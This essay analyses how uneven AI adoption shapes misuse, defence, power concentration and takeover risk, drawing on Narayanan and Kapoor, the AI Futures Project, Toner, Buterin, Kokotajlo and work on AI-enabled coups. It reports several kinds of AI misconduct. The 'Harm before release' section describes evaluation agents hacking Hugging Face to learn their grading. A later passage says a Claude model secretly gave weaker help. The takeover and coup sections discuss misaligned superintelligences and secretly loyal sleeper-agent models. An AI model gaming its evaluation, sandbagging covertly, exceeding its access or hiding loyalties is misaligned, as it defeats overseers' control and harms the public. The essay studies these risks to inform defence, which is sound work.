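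Narayanan and Kapoor accept this. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with them about jobs but not about danger. They replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that an attacker does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case on misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability, and on how well society prepares. They had already said in the 2025 guide that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate, and that a reader could accept one without the other. They therefore do not use the slow spread of earlier technologies through factories as a reason to worry less about cyberattacks.

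### Resilience and AI-assisted defence

They would counter misuse through resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. They doubt that training models to refuse dangerous requests will do much, because a request often doesn't show what the output is for. A persuasive email, for example, may be marketing or fraud. They would rather improve the defences an attack has to get past, such as email filters, browser protections and operating systems. For biological weapons, that means screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

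Defenders can also use AI, and they have an advantage because the owner of a computer system has full access to it and can look for weaknesses before an attacker finds them. Narayanan and Kapoor point to fuzzers, programs that feed unusual inputs to software to make it fail. Fuzzers have long found flaws on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, they became mainly defensive tools. Earlier in the internet's history, however, 15-year-olds could for a time bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

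For these reasons the two authors oppose strict limits on who can have powerful AI, which they call nonproliferation. Such limits could deprive defenders of the best tools and leave much of the economy dependent on a few models with the same flaws. A leak or a cheaper way to train models could then undo the limits. The authors are more open to milder measures, such as testing models before release, if these give defenders more time.

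This answer is in tension with the rest of their argument. They expect institutions to take years to adopt useful AI, but they also think publicly available abilities trail the frontier by a few months at most. A hospital that is slow to buy diagnostic software will probably be slow to buy better security. Their 2026 essay lists schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the under-defended systems that will be at real risk.

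Some defences avoid the problem because a few suppliers can act for everyone, and this is where resilience looks most plausible. An email provider can improve its filter for all its customers overnight, and a handful of DNA suppliers can screen orders for the public. Resilience looks least plausible where each organisation has to do the work alone. A hospital's outdated equipment, for example, is harder to protect because somebody has to go and update or replace it.

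Resilience also requires governments to act, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that the American government has done little. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas the president can restrict an AI company with a single order. Slow adoption may leave time for these preparations, but it does not ensure that anyone makes them.

### Harm before release

Events in 2026 also weakened the claim that harm comes mainly from deployment. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents gained access to the internet during an evaluation and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This did not depend on any customer adopting the agents. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (September 2026) that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, been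 too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

They now consider it plausible that AI agents will give attackers the advantage, and they call for urgent action. They argue that AI companies should be liable for what their agents do and should have to meet standards for how they organise safety work. They still think that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also see support for their expectation of gradual change, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were bad at hiding their tracks and far from causing serious harm. This is somewhat reassuring, although agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the evidence.

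Their exclusion of military AI leaves another gap, because armed forces can adopt AI secretly and do not answer to customers. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a talk to AI researchers, Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This answer is about jobs and does not address the AI Futures Project's rebuttal, which is about what a developer could do with such a system before anyone else had adopted it.

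## The view that the fastest adopters decide the outcome

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same uneven adoption. The project argues that they looked at the most cautious users of AI, while the most aggressive users will set the pace. Some government archives still resist computers, but it thinks this matters less than the politician several levels above them who won office by being good at Twitter. This is close to Hirshleifer's best-shot rule, in which the largest single contribution determines the outcome, except that here the contribution may be harmful.

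### Adoption without permission

The decision systems on Narayanan and Kapoor's list were hard to adopt. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay the supplier, connect the tool to its records and train its doctors. With a general-purpose chatbot, a doctor can skip these steps, type in a treatment plan and ask whether anything is missing, and the hospital may never find out. People often use chatbots this way against their employer's policy.

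The AI Futures Project supported this with figures that were no more than a year old in 2025. In one study, 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In another, from 2024, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. 62% of programmers used AI to help them code, and another 14% planned to start soon. These figures are too old to describe present use, but they show that whole professions can take up AI faster than their institutions approve it.

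These figures are weaker evidence of how much people rely on AI. The doctors' figure is also hard to reconcile with the survey that Narayanan and Kapoor cite, in which far fewer doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. "Clinical decisions" may include many smaller questions. And a doctor who consults a chatbot still makes the decision, so the doctor remains a check on its use even though the hospital's purchasing department no longer is.

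The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. It cites the American tariffs of April 2025. Reporters noticed that the odd formula behind them matched what four popular chatbots recommended when asked for a tariff policy. The government denied using AI, so the case is unproven, but a staff member could have got that formula from a chatbot in a single session.

Technology companies may also be less cautious than hospitals. In July 2025 the social network X released an untested update to its chatbot, Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler" for hours. X briefly took Grok down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it factual questions.

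### How a developer pulls ahead

On this view, the adopters that matter most are AI developers, governments and armed forces. The AI Futures Project's case depends mainly on the developers, who face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. On governments, the project cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, and it suggests that AI could influence the rules that apply to AI. On armed forces, it can cite large contracts but has little information about actual use.

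The process starts when a developer finishes a model and gives it to its own researchers. They write code and run experiments faster, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the work again. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months of unaided work. If the current model makes research 1.5 times as fast as unaided work, the next generation takes 8 months. If that generation makes research twice as fast as unaided work, the second takes 6 months, and if the second makes it three times as fast, the third takes 4. The developer has built three generations in 18 months, while a rival working without AI is halfway through its second. If the developer has released none of them, the public is still using the original model, and a survey of AI use might show no change.

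This view does not require a sudden breakthrough. The AI Futures Project agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that automation of research will increase gradually, but expects the increase to become very steep.

Developers do hold models back. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had built but not released a model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. A developer can also sell a model but limit what customers do with it. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker help with building advanced AI without telling users. Researchers sharply criticised this, and Anthropic has since modified the limit.

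### How much research AI does

The developers' own documents show that their use of AI grew very quickly in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May, up from the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding tool in February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

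Anthropic later began to measure its research and development more broadly. *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Claude led 26% of that work in August, compared with none in February. Claude "leads" a task when it completes most of it from a general instruction, under human supervision. Anthropic did about 90% of its research and development in collaboration with Claude, which handled large parts of it under close direction.

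OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents' total had been below the humans'. Adoption was uneven even among these people, who build the technology. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices outside customers pay, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

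AI performs best when someone else has set the goal. In one Anthropic project, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

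Choosing what to do next is harder for the models. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had chosen a poor next step, and asked its models what they would have done. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session ended, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. That model was Mythos Preview. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's data fit this pattern. High-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' output, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

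The companies expect to close this gap. By March 2028, OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that in May, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%.

None of these figures directly measures how much faster AI improves. Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 came closest. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. The general trend is also hard to interpret. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best models' scores began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. That was ten months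 before Anthropic launched its coding tool, so the use of AI in research is very unlikely to have been the main cause. Epoch AI points instead to new training methods that appeared at around the same time.

### Computing power as a limit

Research needs experiments as well as researchers, and experiments need chips. If a company's staff work four times faster with the same chips, they will spend more of their time waiting for results. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates the size of this effect. (Redwood Research is a nonprofit that works on AI safety.) If L is how many times faster the staff work and C is how many times more computing power they have for experiments, then:

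Speed of algorithmic research = L^0.55 × C^0.45

With L = 4 and C = 1, research goes about 2.15 times as fast. In this estimate, roughly two thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms. The rest comes from larger training runs, which faster staff do not speed up. Overall progress is therefore ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75 times the normal speed.

The figure of 4 comes from Anthropic's staff survey in the spring of 2026, and Redwood Research's author doubts it. His best guess at the time was 1.55, which, in the same formula, makes overall progress about 1.2 times as fast as normal. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also warns that people answer such surveys unreliably. The exponents are also uncertain. If the exponent on L is anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7, a fourfold gain in staff speed makes overall progress between 1.3 and 2.1 times as fast.

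An episode at OpenAI suggests that chips are scarce. In August 2026 the company put new security restrictions on work with its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59%. Researchers quickly shifted chips to work on other models, which offset about 85% of the drop.

The AI Futures Project can accept much of this objection. Scarce computing power weakens the feedback loop but doesn't stop it. Redwood Research's formula gives overall progress about 4.7 times as fast if staff work 30 times faster, which is about as far as Redwood trusts the formula. METR adds that research could speed up substantially before AI automates all of it. But the objection makes the most explosive versions of the scenario less likely, unless AI also finds ways to learn more from each experiment.

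### Whether a short lead could be decisive

On this view, a faster developer is dangerous because a small lead might be enough to dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that this could happen even in a gradual takeoff. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough that the leader could take over the world, whether or not it tries to.

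Kokotajlo started from a prediction that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He claimed that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have defeated the whole world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of a 30-year lead is about four months to three years, and technology projects sometimes have leads that long. He estimated a chance of at least 30% that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

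The fastest adopter can decide the outcome only if it keeps its discoveries secret. Britain tried this during the Industrial Revolution and failed, but Kokotajlo thought that one company would leak less than a whole economy. He noted that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb. He admitted that the historical comparison is rough, and a navy that can sink every older ship still can't govern the countries that own those ships.

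In his later *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of his argument because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose rivals discover 100 useful ideas a year and the leader has 300 that nobody else knows, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone then works ten times faster, rivals can find those 300 ideas in about four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 secret ideas, which rivals would have taken 30 years to find at the old pace.

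The leader's lead in time therefore depends largely on who speeds up. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, its rivals get them too and the lead shrinks dramatically. If every project keeps its ideas to itself, the lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the gap in time doesn't change. The lead in time grows if the leader speeds up more than its rivals, for instance because it alone has an AI that is good at research. In that case, the advantage would come from uneven adoption among developers.

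Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably have enough of a lead. He also became more interested in points of no return, which might come well before anyone could take over the world.

### Close rivals

The evidence from 2026 fits the two-car analogy better than the idea of a lone leader. OpenAI and Anthropic both use agents throughout their research, so neither is alone in gaining speed from them, and other developers are some months behind. Weaker rivals could also form a coalition and share what they know. Kokotajlo doubted that this would be easy, because AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face.

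Close competition makes it less likely that one company will dominate, but it also discourages a developer from withdrawing a suspect model, as in *AI 2027*. A balance of power also depends on each side's AI obeying its owner. The AI Futures Project describes a future in which the United States and China each rely on an AI system to defend against the other, and the two systems make a deal.

### Other people's adoption

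Even a developer with far better AI than anyone else would need other people to act on the AI's output, a point Anthropic makes about its own technology. More intelligence cannot reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring forward an election fixed by a constitution. The AI Futures Project concedes that factories will change more slowly than offices, but it expects superintelligent AI to help remove obstacles, for example by persuading officials to cut red tape. Kokotajlo similarly imagines a company that gains control of a government through lobbying and activism, without having to fight it.

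These replies assume that AI can become much more persuasive than people. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why the limit should be at the human level, but admits it does not know where the limit is. Without such persuasive ability, it is much less clear how a developer would turn better research into political control. Causing harm requires less cooperation than gaining political control, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

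The developer also needs money. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that investors or a parent company could support a secretive project for about five years, and cited DeepMind, which was then losing roughly a billion dollars a year. Frontier developers now spend far more than that on chips. If computing power limits research as much as Redwood Research estimates, a leader that keeps its best models to itself gives up some of the income it needs to buy more chips.

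## The view that delay gives defenders time

The gap between the leading AI developers and everyone else can also protect people. A dangerous ability usually appears first in models that only a few companies have, so for a while most criminals can't use it. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that society should use that time to prepare for when they can.

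Toner mostly accepts the argument she is answering. AI is getting better at coding and science, which could make it much easier to attack power grids or engineer diseases. Some people will try, and society isn't ready to stop them reliably. She rejects only the usual conclusion, that the only way to prevent a catastrophe is to keep models with these abilities from spreading.

### Why a fixed ability gets cheaper

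Toner distinguishes two kinds of target for AI policy. A frontier target covers whichever models are the most capable at the time. A fixed-capability target covers every model that can do some particular thing, such as help a novice make smallpox in a garage. Training the best model in the world costs more each year, but matching what last year's best model could do costs less, because chips improve and training methods become more efficient. (Two years after GPT-3 appeared, a company offered the same performance for about a tenth of the estimated training cost.)

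Suppose the first model with a dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train, and the cost of matching it falls by two-thirds each year. Matching it would cost about $12 million after four years and $1.4 million after six. At first a government would have to watch a handful of companies, but by year six it would have to watch thousands, many of them small. If any one of them published its model's weights, attackers wouldn't have to train a model themselves.

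Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, inspectors could guard a few enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to check anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner's objection doesn't apply to export controls aimed at the most advanced AI. These controls cannot stop someone from connecting eight chips in a basement, but they might limit who can build a computing cluster with hundreds of thousands of chips. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Toner said that keeping China from accumulating huge numbers of the most advanced chips was a reasonable way to try to limit its most advanced AI.

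### The adaptation buffer

Toner's alternative is to treat the gap between frontier models and widely available ones as an adaptation buffer, a period when people know what attackers will soon be able to do. The time to prepare is:

Date when the ability is widely available − date when people can clearly see it coming

Developers can give defenders more time by delaying the wide release of an ability, and researchers can do so by getting better at predicting it. Suppose an ability first appears in a private model in January 2030 and in an open-weight model in January 2031. If nobody expected it, defenders have 12 months. If tests in July 2029 show it is close, they have 18 months. If open-weight developers also wait an extra six months, defenders have 24.

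Uplift experiments can provide this kind of warning. Toner cited OpenAI's statement that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. She concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun, which means it has been running since at least 2025.

Many of the defences Toner suggests do not need AI. Governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA (which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour), stockpile protective equipment, and pay for antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. For cybersecurity, they could help infrastructure companies change their practices and plan how the economy would recover from a large attack. Software companies could build the best models into defensive products before attackers get equally good ones. Toner isn't an expert in biosecurity or cybersecurity and offers these only as examples.

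She doesn't promise that this will work. If AI advances very quickly, several new threats could arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. A new technique could also make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Defenders might then have almost no time to prepare, because attackers would already have the weights.

Her argument also leaves out AI takeover. She is much less confident that adaptation would help there, because people have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools but none of living with machines more capable than themselves.

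### The case for keeping dangerous models from spreading

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) sets out the position that Toner criticises. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang later became Meta's AI chief. They expect rival states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening sabotage. Terrorists are less predictable, so the three want to limit what terrorists can do.

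Proponents of this view think attackers have the advantage in both biology and critical infrastructure. An engineered virus copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. Power and water systems can run for years or decades without security updates because operators can't interrupt the service, the software's maker has gone out of business, or other equipment needs the old version. Proponents accept that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is easier to defend. They also think a technology should spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers.

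Their plan has three parts. One is compute security, which means knowing where advanced AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Sellers would need licences that name the chips and the buyer, and inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there. Chips could also calculate their location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down if someone had moved them to the wrong country.

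Information security protects model weights and research ideas from thieves, and from employees who believe everyone should have them. Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop terrorists, but they don't require it to stop a rival superpower's best spies. Stopping those spies as well could take years and would drive away many of the foreign researchers American companies need. Hendrycks and colleagues also propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

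AI security consists of safeguards on the models that people can use. Developers would filter inputs and outputs, check customers' identities, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. A virologist with a legitimate project could then get help that an anonymous user could not.

No pillar has to be perfect, because an attacker has to get past all of them. If each independently stopped 90% of attackers, only one in 1,000 would succeed (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But the pillars can fail together. When someone publishes a model's weights, information security has failed, and attackers can also strip out the safeguards and ignore the identity checks. Only the control of chips remains, and it does little against people who need just a few chips to run a finished model.

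Toner and Hendrycks and colleagues disagree less than it first appears. She reads them as wanting to stop the spread indefinitely, but they write that nonproliferation is "not a permanent solution" and that it gives governments time to make society more resilient. She also supports modest delays, including the current lag between private frontier models and their open equivalents. She finds that many supporters of nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of only a year or two. These supporters are often at least as worried about AI takeover as about terrorism, but talk about terrorists because that sounds more respectable.

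The remaining dispute is about how to divide effort between controls and defences. Toner's approach looks better if controls soon become unworkable and defences take a year or two to build. If an adequate defence against engineered diseases would take ten years, a short delay is not enough, and stricter controls are easier to justify. But those controls would have to work for most of the ten years, and Toner doubts they would.

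### Avoidance, defence and remedy

Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to plan how defenders should use the time. They define adaptation as anything that reduces the harm from an AI ability without changing the ability or who can get it. Climate policy similarly distinguishes between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world.

Adaptation can act at three points between a capability and its wider impact. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or threatens punishment for it, so people are less likely to attempt it. Defence makes an attempt less likely to cause the initial harm. Remedy limits the damage that follows.

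One of the paper's examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure. Suppose an electricity network faces 10 serious attempts a year, 20% succeed, and each success costs $100 million. The expected loss is 10 × 20% × $100 million, or $200 million a year. If AI doubles both the number of attempts and the chance of success, the expected loss rises to $800 million a year. The figures are invented, but the measures in the table are among those the paper suggests.

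| Where it acts | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance, before the use | Countries cooperate to trace and prosecute attackers | Attempts fall from 20 to 15 a year |
| Defence, before the initial harm | AI finds and repairs flaws, and companies share warnings | The chance of success falls from 40% to 20% |
| Remedy, before the wider impact | Hospitals have backup power, and engineers rehearse restarting the grid | The cost of each success falls from $100 million to $50 million |

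The expected loss is now 15 × 20% × $50 million, or $150 million. That is less than it was before attackers had AI, even though the attackers still have the same model.

Remedies are especially useful when adoption is uneven, because they can work even where somebody else has failed to prepare. A hospital with its own generator still has power even if the electricity company has not repaired its software.

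Adaptation also interferes less with legitimate work. A developer that removes virology knowledge from a model makes it less useful to terrorists, but also to students and scientists who study diseases. Screening DNA orders hinders terrorists without affecting students.

To use the delay, defenders need institutions that can spot a risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. Bernardi and colleagues warn that societies often fail at this, noting that governments took decades to act after the dangers of smoking were widely understood. If the delay with AI lasted only months, governments would have to act far faster.

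### Buterin's reply to *AI 2027*

Toner doubts that adaptation would help much against an AI takeover. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, is more hopeful. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a superintelligent AI called Consensus-1 releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in 2030 and kills nearly everyone. Buterin objects that the leading AI has gained enormous powers by then, while everyone else's defences have hardly changed. The scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that a world capable of developing those cures should also be able to fit its buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors that detect new viruses.

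He gives rough figures for what such measures could achieve. Cleaner air might cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling infected people at once so they can isolate by another factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by another 1.5. Together, these would cut the spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5, or 18. A case of a very contagious disease such as measles that would otherwise infect 15 people would then infect an average of 15 ÷ 18, or about 0.8, and the outbreak would die out.

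That result depends on nearly universal adoption. If only half the population had these protections, the average case would still infect 15 × (½ + ½ × 1/18), or about 7.9 people, assuming that everyone mixes evenly and that the protections reduce only how many others a person infects. That number would fall below one only if about 99% of people had the protections. Partial adoption would still slow the disease, and early detection could give people time to isolate.

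Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker who alone has a superintelligent bug-finder will find many flaws, but software makers who also have one can remove the flaws before release. People could also use a loyal personal AI to check what a more persuasive AI tells them. Buterin admits that getting everyone to use such a tool within a few years would be very hard. He would start with politicians, officials and programmers, whose decisions matter most.

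He thinks defenders do not need a complete victory, because a good chance that an attack would partly fail might deter an AI that already has a lot to lose. But this would require that the defences were under local control, that Consensus-1 could not hack all of them at once, and that it did not control public debate so thoroughly that nobody wanted to build them.

Because of these conditions, he distrusts a single dominant project, even a well-meaning one. He still wants to slow the development of superintelligence, but he thinks defence becomes unrealistic when one developer gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore sees more risk in opposing open-weight models and in racing to beat China.

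The best reply comes from Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, an online discussion of Buterin's essay. He argues that by that point in the story, nobody trustworthy can build the defences. All the superintelligent AIs are misaligned, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend, but the company and the government trust them. The AIs could run many impressive safety projects while neglecting the few that might stop them. Abram Demski, another participant, added that hundreds of AI companies might not help if they all trained their models with similar methods and data.

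Kokotajlo also thinks a friendly AI six months behind the leader would probably lose. He would be more optimistic if several companies were within three months of one another and at least one of them had an AI that was really on people's side. But he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to set a company back by more than three months.

Tom Davidson, who built the compute-centric takeoff model, disagreed. He argued that a takeover and the physical defences against it would both take years to prepare, so a six-month gap might matter less than Kokotajlo feared. Staff at the leading company could also ask human experts to list the best defensive projects, then compare that list with the AI's. An obviously good idea missing from the AI's list would be a warning. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what such an omission meant.

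Buterin is right that the scenario gives defenders too little new technology, but his alternative needs a second developer close behind the first, with an AI that people can trust. If such a developer exists, wider adoption of advanced AI makes a takeover harder. People may be no safer, however, if every leading AI is misaligned and they rely on those AIs for defence. Kokotajlo himself agrees that building one dominant AI project should not be the only plan.

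### Restricted early access

Buterin wants defenders to have powerful AI, but releasing a strong hacking model to everyone would also help attackers. Keeping it from everyone would leave defenders unprepared when a criminal stole it or got something similar. Restricted early access is a compromise in which a developer gives chosen defenders a model before the public can use it. *The Deferral Trap*, published by CPPPE at the University of Maryland, describes how Anthropic took this approach with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

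The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, uses the broader term "differential access" for policies that favour defenders. In *Policy Actions for Enabling Cyber Defense Through Differential Access*, it warns that criminals may otherwise adopt AI faster than defenders. Under its framework, developers can promote low-risk abilities widely, limit riskier ones to vetted users, and deny the most dangerous ones to all but a few defenders.

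A scheme that gives vetted users more access might have several tiers. The makers of operating systems and major security products could use a model with very few safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers could use it to prove that a flaw could be exploited, but not to plan an attack on a particular target. Everyone else would get the ordinary version. If a model were extremely dangerous, its owner could allow only its own staff to use it, run mock attacks on other organisations and tell them the results.

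Which defenders should get early access depends on how well they can use the model, how securely they can keep it, and how many other people they protect. A small water company may have nobody who can run an AI security tool, and its control systems may be decades old. The developer can help it indirectly by giving early access to the firms that make or monitor those systems. But suppliers with many customers are also attractive targets. In an attack discovered in 2020, hackers hid malicious code in an update from the software company SolarWinds, and about 18,000 organisations received the update.

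In Hirshleifer's terms, early access is meant to turn a weakest-link problem into a best-shot one, because one capable supplier can repair a flaw for all its customers. This works well when updates install automatically. Suppose 10,000 organisations use a program, and its maker repairs a serious flaw. If automatic updates reach 95% of them within a week, 500 remain exposed. If each organisation has to install the repair itself and only 60% do so within six months, 4,000 remain exposed. Those 4,000 may be in more danger than before, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw.

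Critics worry about the organisations left without access. Jaya Baloo, security chief at Aisle, argues in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* that restrictions can widen the gap between well-resourced organisations and everyone else. According to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem to be less involved in developers' programmes than large technology firms. A Lawfare article compares Anthropic's small group of partners with OpenAI's larger, tiered programme and finds that neither company has a concrete strategy for helping the neediest organisations turn access into better defences.

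### How much time each defender needs

A delay fully protects an organisation only if it lasts longer than the organisation takes to prepare. Suppose a new hacking ability becomes widely available after 12 months. A browser maker needs one month to prepare, a large bank needs six, and a small water company needs 20. The browser maker and the bank will be ready, but the water company will be exposed for eight months.

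A six-month delay in release would cut that exposure to two months. Sending the water company engineers and money might do more. If this help halved its preparation time to 10 months, the company would be ready without any delay. Both approaches assume that the company starts work when the buffer begins. If it waits for the first attacks, the whole buffer is wasted.

Each extra month of delay reduces the total loss from ordinary fraud, because a few more organisations finish preparing. An engineered disease is a weakest-link harm, because one DNA supplier that doesn't screen its orders can be enough to let it through. A longer delay would do little to prevent the first infection unless it lasted until every supplier had started screening, although vaccines and protective equipment could still limit the damage.

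The view therefore holds only if the buffer is long enough for the defences that matter, and if the weakest defenders use it or somebody acts for them. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* gives a reason to doubt the second condition. It reports that since April 2026, new models have found more software flaws, and found them faster, but organisations have not repaired them any faster. If that continues, delaying a model's release will leave the water company with more known flaws but still nobody to fix them.

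## The view that unequal adoption concentrates power and weakens oversight

Weak defenders such as small water companies often need help from a government, and a government that has fallen behind on AI may not be able to give it. The people who are ahead could also become a threat. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) describe in *AI-Enabled Coups* how a small group with advanced AI could seize control of a country. Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that the American government is adopting AI too slowly to deal with the threats AI creates or to check the companies that build it. The two arguments are related (Hadshar commented on drafts of Vaintrob's essay), but they support different conclusions about how much AI the state should use.

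### Seizing power without accomplices

Seizing or holding a country takes soldiers to fight, officials to run the government and workers to keep the economy going. Any of them can refuse, which spreads power through society. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could replace them once it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They think the most likely plotters are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and that such a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

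People's ability to refuse orders can make a coup much less likely to succeed. Suppose a plot needs ten commanders, and each independently has a 50% chance of going along with it. The chance that all ten do so is 0.5^10, or about one in 1,000. If AI systems that always obey replace five of the commanders, the chance rises to about 3%. If they replace nine, it rises to 50%. Real commanders' choices aren't independent, because they watch one another and may join whichever side looks likely to win. A plot may also need fewer people than this. Davidson and colleagues note that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when those battalions could stop other forces from intervening.

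They describe three ways in which AI could make a coup easier. One is singular loyalty, where AI systems answer to a single leader. A head of state could push for military AI that puts his orders above the law, and competition with other countries could push armed forces to adopt it quickly, without good safeguards. In civilian government, loyal AI could run surveillance and censorship and target political opponents. Strikes would achieve little if AI could do the strikers' jobs. The new ruler could eventually replace his own supporters with AI too.

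An AI system with a secret loyalty appears to serve the public while working for someone else. A chief executive who had already replaced his researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models would build the same loyalty into their successors, and the armed forces might deploy them without knowing about it. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their real goals until they can act on them, to show that this is possible.

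Exclusive access to advanced AI gives a few people abilities that nobody else has. Rising costs, a government takeover of AI development or the automation of AI research could each leave one project far ahead. An executive at that project could cite security as a reason to keep the best model to himself. He could use it to design weapons without engineers who might report him, or to hack the army's existing robots and drones. He could also use it to weaken a democracy slowly, by writing propaganda and finding loopholes in the constitution.

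In a short story that combines all three, the American government merges frontier AI development into one project in 2030. The project's director replaces his researchers with AI that obeys only him, and on that AI's advice he makes every later system secretly loyal to him. Security tests miss this because the project is far ahead of anyone who might check its work. The army adopts the systems, and the director orders combat robots to surround the White House.

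### Which of these dangers need uneven adoption

| Danger | What it requires | What would remain if everyone had equally good AI |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | An army or government that relies heavily on AI under one person's control | Nearly all of it |
| Secret loyalty | Wide use of a compromised developer's systems, and testers who cannot detect the problem | Some of it, since even good testers might miss a hidden loyalty |
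| Exclusive access | A small group with much stronger AI than anyone else | Very little |

Exclusive access is a form of uneven adoption, so it would shrink if rivals and regulators caught up. Singular loyalty would remain a risk even if every country and company had the same models, because a president could still use them to replace soldiers who might have disobeyed him. That risk depends on how deeply the army has adopted AI and whose orders the AI follows, so slow adoption by the armed forces protects against it.

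Uneven adoption adds to the danger of secret loyalties in AI models, because they are harder to find when the developer has much better AI than the people inspecting its models. But a secretly loyal model must also be widely used to seize power, so wider adoption makes the danger worse if customers all buy from the same compromised supplier.

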